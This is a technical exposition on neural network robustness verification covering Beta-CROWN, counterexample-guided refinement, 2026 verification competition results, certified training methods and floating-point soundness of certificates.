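For years, the verifiers inside branch and bound were linear-programming solvers, which can add a split's condition, such as x ≥ 0, as one more inequality. These solvers are slow and hard to run on graphics processors. CROWN is much faster, but its backward pass cannot include the condition, and ignoring it can make a split useless or even harmful.

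The example network shows how. (Linear bounds with a lower slope of 0 already certify it, so the split is only for illustration.) Split the first neuron and take the case x ≥ 0, where a = x exactly. If the verifier keeps the old bound b ≤ −0.5x + 0.5, the margin over rival 2 satisfies

1.25 + a − b ≥ 1.25 + x − (−0.5x + 0.5) = 0.75 + 1.5x.

CROWN minimises this over the original range [−1, 1] and gets −0.75 at x = −1, which is outside this case. The bound was 0.25 before the split, so splitting has made a successful proof fail.

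Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for moving a constraint into the function being minimised. Choose any number β ≥ 0 and subtract βx from the bound. Wherever x ≥ 0, this can only lower it, so the result is still a valid lower bound for this case:

0.75 + (1.5 − β)x.

Its minimum over [−1, 1] is 0.75 − |1.5 − β|. Raising β from 0 to 1.5 raises this minimum from the earlier −0.75 to 0.75, and any β between 0.75 and 2.25 is enough to prove the margin positive. The margin over rival 1 is at least 0.5 in this case, even with β = 0. In the other case, x < 0, the bounds with β = 0 are 0.5 and 0.25. All four bounds are positive, so the label is certified.

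In a deeper network, the split neuron may lie many layers from the input. When the backward pass reaches its layer, the method subtracts β from the neuron's coefficient if the neuron's input is fixed as positive, and adds β if it is fixed as negative. The pass then continues to the input. Each split neuron has its own multiplier β, and gradient ascent adjusts these multipliers and the slopes α of the lower lines together. As with the slopes alone, the search can stop at any time.

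Wang and colleagues prove that the best multipliers give the same bound as the linear program if both use the same ranges for the hidden neurons. Their method can also tighten those ranges, which most linear-programming verifiers leave fixed. In the example, tightening them would show that the second neuron is off when x ≥ 0, which would raise the bound from 0.75 to its true value of 1.25.

The multipliers also expose contradictory splits. Suppose the search has fixed both x − 0.5 and −x − 0.5 as positive. No x satisfies both, but a verifier that ignores the constraints may keep splitting this empty part. Subtracting β times each expression adds β to the lower bound, because the two expressions sum to −1. The bound rises without limit as β grows, so the verifier can soon stop splitting the part. Wang and colleagues point out that without a check of this kind, branch and bound with plain bound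 propagation isn't complete.

On a standard set of CIFAR-10 problems, the new method was up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programming. A user who runs out of time can stop it early and take the lowest bound among the finished and remaining parts, which is valid for the whole input set. α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on this work, has since gained cutting planes (extra inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of values) and rules for splitting activations other than ReLU.

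### Shrinking the region where a counterexample could be

A failed proof also narrows down where a counterexample could be. Program analysts have long used this information in counterexample-guided refinement, which checks whether the program can produce a suspected counterexample and, if not, refines the abstraction to exclude it. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) adapts the idea to DeepPoly. It uses the whole region of suspected counterexamples instead of a single one, because a concrete counterexample is hard to construct in this setting.

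Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1], and two outputs:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5).

The claim is that y₂ − y₁ is always positive. The second ReLU is stable, since its input is at least 0.5. For the first, DeepPoly uses y₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which gives

y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5.

The minimum of the right-hand side is −0.5, so the proof fails. But any counterexample must satisfy y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0, which requires x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3. Within the original square, this is possible only if x₁ is in [−1, 0] and x₂ is in [−1, −2/3]. In that corner, x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−1/3, 1] instead of [−2, 2].

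With these ranges, DeepPoly's upper line becomes y₁ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25, and the lower bound on y₂ − y₁ is 0.25. This lower bound applies only to the small region, but it is positive, so that region contains no counterexample. No other part of the square could contain one, so the claim is true on the whole square.

In general, a linear-programming solver computes the new ranges and DeepPoly runs again, for up to five rounds. Yang and colleagues tested 50 digit images on each of four networks, at radii chosen to be difficult:

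| hidden layers × neurons | radius | proved by DeepPoly | proved after refinement | average time after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 13 minutes |
| 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 28 minutes |
| 6 × 200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 2 hours 29 minutes |

The gain is large, but the method is slow, taking about 17 hours on the slowest image. More rounds hardly helped. Of the 15 images left unproved on the smallest network, 20 rounds settled two, and 50 rounds settled no others. The ranges eventually stop shrinking, and the method can't go further because it never splits a neuron. Later work, such as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), uses counterexamples to guide the splitting itself.

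### The 2026 competition

The annual competition compares verifiers under equal conditions. The organisers run every tool themselves, on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each property. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportionate share, so a benchmark with 1,080 properties counts no more than one with 12. The main track had 24 benchmarks, for a maximum of 2,400. These are the top three of 13 tools, together with the much simpler SuperSimple, which came ninth:

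| tool | score | properties proved | counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools, as in the year before, combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. SuperSimple's results give some idea of how much splitting contributes. The tool runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with tuned slopes, and gives up without splitting if all three fail. It found most of the counterexamples that the winner found, but only about a quarter as many proofs.

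That comparison overstates the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some benchmarks leave out properties that CROWN can prove alone. The effect also varies by benchmark. On fully connected image classifiers, SuperSimple proved 21 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 25. On the collision-avoidance networks, SuperSimple proved 54 and α,β-CROWN proved 139. The top three tools each settled all 186 collision-avoidance properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per property. When researchers first attempted these properties, some took days and others never finished.

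Vibecheck, a new tool, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University "vibe-coded" it in two months, directing Anthropic's AI coding tool, Claude Code, to write the program, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It combines zonotopes, linear bounds with tuned slopes, exact solvers and a branch-and-bound search on graphics processors. Bak is one of the competition's organisers, but the scores come from automated runs, and the organisers recorded no wrong answer from Vibecheck. Its result suggests that an expert team with AI tools can now reproduce in months what took other groups years to develop, at least when the methods are already published.

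Many of the properties were not about label stability. One benchmark tests whether a network that estimates the size of a database query's result gives larger estimates for larger inputs. Another tests whether predicted settings for a power grid stay within the grid's physical limits, up to a tolerance, and a third tests whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. The verifier still has to bound an output over a set of inputs, so the same search applies.

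### What still times out

Konstantin Kaulen, another of the organisers, measured what complete verification still costs on networks trained to be easy to certify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out:

| images and radius | timeouts, standard width | timeouts, wider network |
|---|---|---|
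| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 658 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 134 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), 1/255 | 236 | 401 |

The overall timeout rate is just under 5%, but it reaches 14.33% for the wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, where timeouts alone leave the true share of correct and stable images uncertain by up to that many percentage points. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255, so size alone doesn't predict how hard a network is to verify.

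The 2,994 unfinished searches would have taken almost 35 days if run one after another, without producing a single result. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for training methods, because a more robust network is of little practical use if proving its robustness takes too much computation.

He turned 60 of these queries, chosen to range from easy to unsolved, into a competition benchmark. α,β-CROWN settled the most, 38, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 33 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. Even α,β-CROWN left 22 queries unsettled, although the networks had been trained with certification in mind.

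## What changes when networks are trained to be certified?

The searches that timed out in the 2026 competition were on networks that Kaulen had trained for certification. Ordinarily trained networks are much harder to certify. Mirman and colleagues note that, for such a network, verifiers can certify only a small percentage of even the images that attacks fail to break.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of training MNIST classifiers. The table gives the share of test images that each network labelled correctly at radius 0.1. The certificates came from an exact solver with a limit of ten minutes per image.

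| training | unperturbed images | under a PGD attack | certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 99.35% | 72.28% | no useful bound |
| on adversarial examples found by PGD | 99.41% | 98.66% | no useful bound |
| on box bounds | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% |

The adversarially trained network withstood the attack slightly more often than the box-trained one, but the solver could prove almost nothing about it.

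One reason is that bounds widen with depth. If each interval is written as a centre and a half-width, an affine step with weight matrix W multiplies the half-widths by |W|, the matrix of the weights' absolute values. For example, if every neuron has 100 inputs of half-width r, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, its value before the ReLU has half-width 10r. If that interval is centred on zero, the ReLU reduces the half-width to 5r. After four such layers, a half-width of 0.01 has grown to 6.25.

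After the first layer, these intervals are usually wider than the neurons' true ranges, because boxes treat neurons that share inputs as independent.

Wider intervals also hurt the other methods. Doubling l and u doubles the height of DeepZ's parallelogram around an unstable ReLU. Wider intervals also make more neurons unstable, and branch and bound may have to split each one.

### Training on the worst scores the bounds allow

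Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct label. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, computed a loss from the output bounds instead. Their system, DiffAI, runs an abstract interpreter inside the training loop. The bounds come from simple arithmetic on the weights, so a program can differentiate them like ordinary scores. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, a 2019 paper built on DiffAI, adds layers that leave the network's normal output unchanged but improve this kind of training.

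DiffAI offered several domains, including a hybrid of boxes and zonotopes. Gowal and colleagues found that boxes alone could do better, given the right loss and a gradual training schedule. Their loss for an image with correct label y is

κ·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ, y),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, z holds the scores of the unchanged image, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. The vector ẑ holds the worst scores the bounds allow: the lower bound for y and the upper bound for every rival. Cross-entropy rises when the correct label's score falls or a rival's score rises, so ℓ(ẑ, y) is at least as large as the loss at any input in the perturbation set.

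The example network shows what one training step does. Suppose L is the correct label at x = 0, the perturbation set is [−1, 1], and κ = 0. Let rival 1 score pa + qb, with p = q = 1 at the start. Boxes let a and b each range over [0, 1], so the worst scores are 1.5 for L, 2 for rival 1 and 1.25 for rival 2. The loss is

log(1 + e^(2 − 1.5) + e^(1.25 − 1.5)) = log(1 + 1.649 + 0.779) ≈ 1.232.

Rival 1's upper bound is p + q, so the loss has the same derivative with respect to both weights: 1.649/3.428, or about 0.481. A gradient step of size 1 lowers p and q to 0.519. Rival 1's upper bound drops to 1.038, the lower bound on the margin rises from −0.5 to 0.462, and the loss falls to 0.879. Boxes now certify L on [−1, 1].

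The step also changes predicted labels elsewhere. At x = 2, rival 1 previously had the highest score, 2, but it now scores 1.04 and the network outputs L. If the training data include x = 2 with rival 1 as the correct label, the ordinary loss on that example pushes p back up. It doesn't change q, because b = 0 there.

Training on both examples can therefore lower q while keeping p high. For example, with p = 1 and q = 0, boxes certify L on [−1, 1] and rival 1 still scores highest at x = 2. This network gives every input the same label as the original, because rival 2 already outscored rival 1 for all negative x. So a network can sometimes become easier to analyse without losing accuracy.

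Training a large network at the full radius from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues began with ε = 0 and raised it slowly while lowering κ from 1 to 1/2. Later methods also choose the initial weights to keep the bounds from growing too large early in training. Training with boxes adds a modest amount of computation. For a small MNIST network, one pass over the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with boxes and 8.5 seconds with PGD.

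Their trained networks had adapted to the box analysis. On MNIST at radius 0.3, it certified nearly as many test images as the exact solver, 91.79% compared with 91.95%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 31.56% and 32.04% at radius 8/255, but the gap was larger at 2/255, where the box analysis certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested the expectation that training with tighter bounds works even better. They trained the same convolutional MNIST network with five kinds of bound and certified each resulting network at radius 0.3 with the method used to train it. To measure each method's tightness, they applied it to one ordinarily trained network, plotted the share of inputs it certified against the radius, and calculated the area under the curve.

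| bounds used in training | tightness | certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| boxes | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN/DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Boxes, the loosest bounds, gave the best result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, reaching 29.0% compared with 24.3% for the best of the tighter methods. Boxes also did best in most experiments on three other datasets, although CROWN-IBP narrowly beat them on one network that classifies pictures of clothes.

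The result for hBox shows that the problem lies in the search for weights. hBox encloses each unstable ReLU in a box but keeps exact affine relations everywhere else, so it certifies every image that boxes certify on the same network. It would therefore have scored at least 86.8% with the weights that reached that score under boxes, but gradient descent on the hBox loss didn't find weights that good.

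Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. One is discontinuity, meaning that a tiny change in a weight can make a bound jump. An example is a network that outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and w a trainable constant. Its true minimum is 1 for every w from −1 to 1. CROWN chooses its lower line by the same area rule as DeepPoly. For w ≤ 0 it uses the flat line and finds the exact bound, 1. Just above w = 0 it switches to the line x + w, and the bound drops to almost 0.

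hBox bounds can jump when a neuron becomes stable, while Box and DeepZ bounds never do. For example, an hBox bound may be constant in a parameter w to the left of a jump and equal to w to the right. On the left, the derivative is zero, so it doesn't indicate that a jump is near. On the right, gradient descent raises w, moving away from the jump instead of back across it.

The other proposed cause is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. When all the first-layer weights shift along a fixed direction, box bounds change in a piecewise linear way. DeepZ and CROWN bounds become ratios of polynomials, because they use slopes of the form u/(u − l), which later layers multiply and add. The upper limit on the degree of these polynomials is 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient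 descent gets stuck.

The best evidence about discontinuity comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened the bounds in box training. In one version, they widened every interval by 2 at each end before each ReLU, and the network reached 73.4% on average. In other versions, they widened each end by at most 2, by an amount that jumped as the weights changed. With few jumps, the result rose to 78.3%, but with very many it fell to 11.3%, about what a network would score by calling every digit a 1. Looser bounds can't explain that drop, because the bounds in these versions were always tighter than in the first.

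The evidence on sensitivity is weaker. It comes largely from DeepZ, the only one of the five methods that is continuous but highly sensitive, and DeepZ differs from boxes in other ways too. The team also tried many modified bounds, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none of them beat boxes.

However, training can combine methods. Starting with CROWN-IBP bounds and gradually switching to box bounds often works better than using box bounds alone. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that box bounds are still at the core of all the leading methods for certified training.

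### Mixing in an attack

The box loss can greatly overstate the worst loss in the perturbation set, while an attack can understate it by missing the worst input. MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and co-authors introduced in 2024, mixes the two:

α·ℓ(ẑ, y) + (1 − α)·ℓ(z_adv, y),

where z_adv holds the scores at the most damaging input that PGD finds. With α = 1 this is pure box training, and with α = 0 it is adversarial training.

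In the original example network, the most damaging input is x = −1, where the loss is 0.869. The box loss is 1.232, so the combined loss with α = 0.5 is about 1.05. At x = −1, a is zero, so the attack part of the loss lowers q but not p. The box part lowers both, although the network needs p at x = 2. A smaller α therefore lowers p less, but it also does less to make the network easy to analyse with boxes.

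The mixed loss can be smaller than the true worst loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates come from a sound verifier that runs after training, and verification usually takes more computation when α is small. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, quote results for De Palma and co-authors' CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation radius of 2/255. Bound propagation without splitting certified 51.35% of the test images, while complete verification certified 63.24%.

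α is not the only setting that matters. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the training radius, the strength of the attack and other settings together, and found better combinations at 2/255 than by changing α alone. They also tested SABR, which propagates a smaller box around an input found by an attack. At small radii, SABR tended to give the highest standard accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed images, and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy.

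### Results in 2026

The six MTL-IBP networks behind Kaulen's competition benchmark show what these methods achieve. The first two columns of figures come from Ladner and colleagues. The last column is the standard accuracy minus the percentages of images that were certified or timed out. Because the verifier is complete, the remaining images are ones that the network labels correctly but for which a counterexample exists.

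| images and radius | network | standard accuracy | certified accuracy | correct, but with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 11.04% |
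| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 9.53% |

Mirman and colleagues reported that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2020 was 60.5%. That figure is consistent only with the smaller radius, 2/255, because CROWN-IBP, another leading method that year, certified about 54% at 2/255 and 33% at 8/255. The best figure at 2/255 has therefore risen by about 5.5 percentage points in six years.

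On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues report a higher certified accuracy than either network in the table, 30.67%, with a standard accuracy of 39.75%.

Progress at 8/255 has been slower. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% in 2018. Kaulen and colleagues reached 35.35% with carefully tuned box training, almost the same as the best MTL-IBP network in the table. The box-trained network's standard accuracy was only 50.98%, so MTL-IBP's main advantage here is higher accuracy on unperturbed images.

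(These comparisons cover ReLU networks. Jovanović and colleagues mention a competitive alternative whose neurons compute ℓ∞ distances.)

Differences of a point or less mean little, because when Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks from different random starts, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points. Many researchers also choose settings by looking at test results. When the team chose them on separate validation images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Some of the drop may instead come from having fewer training images, since the validation images came out of the training set.

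### Where the lost accuracy goes

Ordinary networks exceed 95% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, so 57.19% at 8/255 is a large drop. The drop could come from robustness itself, if resisting every small change to an image means ignoring details that help the network recognise it. It could also come from the analysis, if training excludes accurate, robust networks because box analysis can't certify them.

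Looseness in the final verification explains little of the gap between standard and certified accuracy at 8/255. On the standard-width network, verification timed out on only 1.34% of the images, while 20.36% were classified correctly but had real counterexamples. However, the analysis also shaped the weights during training, which may be why the network has so many counterexamples and misclassifies so many images.

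The example network shows how that can happen. Suppose training had to keep p and q equal. Boxes would certify L on [−1, 1] only if the shared value were below 0.75, but rival 1 wins at x = 2 only if that value is above 0.75. An exact analysis would certify L for any shared value below 1.5, so the lost accuracy at x = 2 would come entirely from the boxes.

Gowal and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and sorted into 1,000 classes, suggests that the analysis can account for most of the cost in practice too. At radius 1/255, they found:

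| training | standard accuracy | accuracy under PGD | certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 51.16% | 0% | no useful bound |
| on adversarial examples | 48.48% | 29.97% | no useful bound |
| on box bounds | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by less than three points, while box training lowered it by 35. The box-trained network was also less accurate under PGD attack. A stronger attack might lower the 29.97%, but it would have to succeed on more than two thirds of those images to reduce it to 9.12%.

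Newer results at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. With the same architecture, Kaulen and colleagues' box-trained network had 69.18% standard and 55.99% certified accuracy, while an MTL-IBP network had 79.87% and 64.54%. Changing the training loss improved both figures, so the box-trained network's lower standard accuracy was not an unavoidable result of robustness. The universal approximation theorem for boxes also implies that accurate networks with precise box bounds exist, though they may be far too large to train.

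The evidence is less clear at 8/255, where box training, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all reach about 35% certified accuracy. This might reflect a limit on how robust such networks can be, or a weakness the four methods share because they all use box bounds in training.

Gowal and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that kept 47.04% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at this radius, compared with 39.9% for their own large box-trained network. This suggests that more robust networks exist, but accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Settling the question would require the true robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks, which verifiers usually can't determine.

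## Does the proof hold for the network as it runs?

The bounds in the previous sections are for a network that computes with real numbers, but a processor stores each number in a limited number of bits and rounds the result of most operations. This rounding affects both the verifier and the deployed network, so their results can differ from each other and from those of the real-number network.

In the example network, the disagreement is harmless. One of a and b is always zero, so computing rival 2's score, 0.25 − a + b, involves at most one rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic this changes the score by at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, and the other two scores are exact. The smallest margin on [−1, 1] is 0.25, so the deployed network gives label L to every number it can receive in that range. But in a large network, each neuron may add up thousands of rounded products, and a certificate may depend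 on a lower bound barely above zero.

### Rounding outwards

If a verifier uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic and reports that a margin is at least 10⁻⁹, rounding may have raised that bound from slightly below zero. The bound therefore doesn't prove that the margin is positive. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Lemesle and colleagues apply this to each operation in PyRAT, which keeps two floating-point numbers with the exact result between them.

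Singh and colleagues built the same precaution into DeepZ by replacing every coefficient of a zonotope with a narrow interval. For an unstable ReLU with l = −1 and u = 2, the slope u/(u − l) is 2/3, which has no finite binary expansion, so DeepZ stores the closest representable numbers below and above it. It also adds small error terms, because regrouping a floating-point sum can change its value.

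These precautions slow the analysis down. PyRAT's sound mode runs only on a CPU, not a GPU, and users can switch it off to save time. Many other tools have no such mode. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum and CORA among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. If such a tool reports a lower bound of 0.05 on a margin, rounding error is unlikely to explain the result, but a bound of 10⁻⁹ is too small to trust.

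### The order of addition

Outward rounding gives bounds that hold for the real-number network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that this is the wrong guarantee to aim for, because the bounds may not hold for the deployed network's output. Doing the analysis in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, since it would still describe a different function from the one the deployed network computes.

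The main difficulty is that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. The usual 64-bit format keeps 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but only the even ones from there to 2⁵⁴. The number 2⁵³ + 1 is missing, and the processor rounds it to 2⁵³. This gives

- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0;
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Precision has a similar effect. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, taken from left to right, is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

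The order in which a neuron adds its products depends on the hardware, the software and how the work is divided among parallel processors, not on the trained weights. On some systems it varies from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore define the deployed output as a set that contains every result the system could produce. A verifier is sound for deployment only if its bounds enclose the whole set.

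They then consider interval analysis in the simplest case, a sum of fixed numbers. With outward rounding, the computed interval always contains the real-number sum. It also contains the deployed network's sum if the network adds in the same order as the verifier. The second guarantee holds because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If x and y lie in their intervals, the rounded value of x + y can't fall below the rounded-down sum of the lower bounds or rise above the rounded-up sum of the upper bounds.

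If the verifier and the network add numbers in different orders, the guarantee fails. The numbers 1, 1 and 2⁵³ are an example. A verifier that adds the 1s first gets 2 and then 2⁵³ + 2, both of which the format can represent exactly. Nothing is rounded, so its interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2. A network that starts from 2⁵³ and adds the 1s one at a time rounds back to 2⁵³ each time, so its result lies outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that whenever a system allows every order, interval analysis misses a possible result for some sums, under any of the standard rounding rules.

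A verifier could avoid this by computing its lower bound in the order that gives the smallest result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find that order. With 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25, starting from the largest number rounds each added 1.25 up to 2, for a total of 2⁵³ + 6. Starting from the smallest gives 3.75 before the last addition and 2⁵³ + 4 after it. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard in general, but haven't proved it.

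The richer domains have the same problem. When the inputs are constants, DeepPoly and CROWN have no relations to use, so they evaluate the sum with interval arithmetic. DeepZ's extra error terms widen the result, but not always by enough. Suppose a network adds nine 1s to 2⁵³ one at a time. Each 1 is lost to rounding, so the result is 2⁵³. A DeepZ analysis that adds the 1s together first gets about 2⁵³ + 9. Its error terms allow for rounding in the one large addition it performs, but the network performs nine. The terms reduce the lower bound by only a few units, so the computed range excludes 2⁵³.

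Singh and colleagues present DeepZ as sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic, and Murray counts both DeepZ and DeepPoly among the verifiers that are sound for a network's floating-point execution. However, DeepZ's bounds cover the deployed sum if the network adds in the same order as the verifier, but can miss it otherwise, as the sum of nine 1s and 2⁵³ shows.

Szász and colleagues also show that someone can build a network that passes verification but behaves differently once deployed. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for such networks.

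For networks that nobody has tampered with, the evidence is more reassuring. Murray looked for false certificates on three ordinarily deployed image classifiers, using a certifier that assumes real arithmetic, and found them only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii researchers normally use, an attack on the certified test images found no image with ordinary 8-bit pixel values that the 32-bit network labelled differently. An attack can miss such images, so this isn't proof that none exist. Murray attributes the result to the networks' tiny rounding errors and to most images passing the check by a wide margin, but the certifier doesn't check either explanation.

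### Covering the deployed network

One remedy is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where every stored number is a whole multiple of one step, such as 1/256. Adding two multiples gives another multiple, so as long as nothing overflows, sums are exact and the order of addition doesn't matter. Multiplication still rounds, but by a known amount. Szász and colleagues suggest this as a way to get certificates that hold in deployment. It requires converting the trained network, and the certificate then covers the converted version.

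Another approach is to fix the order in which the deployed system adds numbers. Interval analysis that follows the same order, precision and rounding rule is then sound for that system. The certificate depends on those details, so a new processor or an updated software library could invalidate it. Fixing the order also removes some of the freedom to reorder work that makes parallel hardware fast.

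Murray leaves the network and the order alone and instead demands a larger margin. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how much a margin can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. If the margin at x exceeds Kε, it stays positive throughout the ball of radius ε. This argument fails for the deployed network, because rounding can make its output jump between two inputs however close they are. So Murray keeps the constant of the real-number network and bounds the rounding errors separately. The check becomes

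deployed margin at x − Kε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0.

E_centre limits how far the deployed margin at x can be from the real one, and E_ball does the same for every other input in the ball. Both are needed to bound the deployed margin at a changed input x′. That margin is at least the real margin at x′ minus E_ball. The real margin at x′ is at least the real margin at x minus Kε, and the real margin at x is at least the deployed margin at x minus E_centre. The deployed margin at x′ is therefore at least the deployed margin at x minus the sum of Kε, E_centre and E_ball.

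The error terms come from a standard result in numerical analysis. When a processor adds n products in any order, the error is at most γₙ times the sum of their absolute values, where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 and u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit ones. Results extremely close to zero need a further tiny term. For nine 1s and 2⁵³, the bound is about 10, so the enclosure extends down to about 2⁵³ − 1 and includes the result that the DeepZ analysis missed.

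Murray carries these errors forward layer by layer. A layer can multiply the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and it adds its own rounding errors. The error formula holds only without overflow, so the certifier also checks that no value can grow too large for the format.

In the example network, each layer contributes a factor of √2 to the bound on each margin's Lipschitz constant, so K = 2, although the true constants are 1. At x = 0 the smaller margin is 1.25, so the check fails at radius 1 even without rounding error. At radius 0.6, the check leaves 1.25 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.05 for rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic the two error terms add up to less than a millionth, so the check succeeds and certifies L for the deployed network on [−0.6, 0.6].

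Murray tested larger networks that had been trained for this kind of certificate. In the table below, HIGGS is a particle-physics task with 28 measurements per input, and EMNIST-ByClass is a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. The last column shows the results when an extra 64-bit run of the network on each input is used to tighten the error terms before deployment.

| task | certified accuracy, real arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case errors | 32-bit, with measurements |
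|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Rounding takes up a much larger share of the margin on CIFAR-10 than on EMNIST-ByClass, because CIFAR-10 images are longer vectors and the radius is smaller. The error terms grow with the length of the input, while Kε grows with the radius. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so network size doesn't explain the large loss of certificates on CIFAR-10. At 64-bit precision, the additional terms remove no certificates. At 16-bit precision, no input passed the check, which is a limitation in practice because many networks now run at 16 bits or fewer.

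GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, also has a mode that accounts for rounding in 32-bit networks. Switching from real arithmetic to this mode reduced its certified accuracy from 41.26% to 0.02% on the same CIFAR-10 network, and from 97.09% to 90.46% on MNIST. Murray attributes the losses to GPUPoly adding an allowance for rounding error at every product, because these allowances compound through the layers. Murray developed the competing method, but the comparison gives an idea of how much certified accuracy an abstract domain can lose when it accounts for floating-point rounding.

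### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Rounding is only one way for a certificate to be wrong. A verifier can also contain an ordinary programming error, like the pooling bug that led two leading tools to certify false properties. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted these incorrect results or missing counterexamples:

| tool | count | where they occurred |
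|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classification, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification |
| SuperSimple | 14 | all on networks built from logical formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | both on image generation |
| CORA | 1 | on networks built from logical formulas |
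| α,β-CROWN | 1 | on SoundnessBench |

A tool loses points both for false proofs and for correctly saying that a property is false without supplying a valid counterexample, and the penalty count doesn't separate the two. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so we can infer little about Agate's proofs from its 955 penalties.

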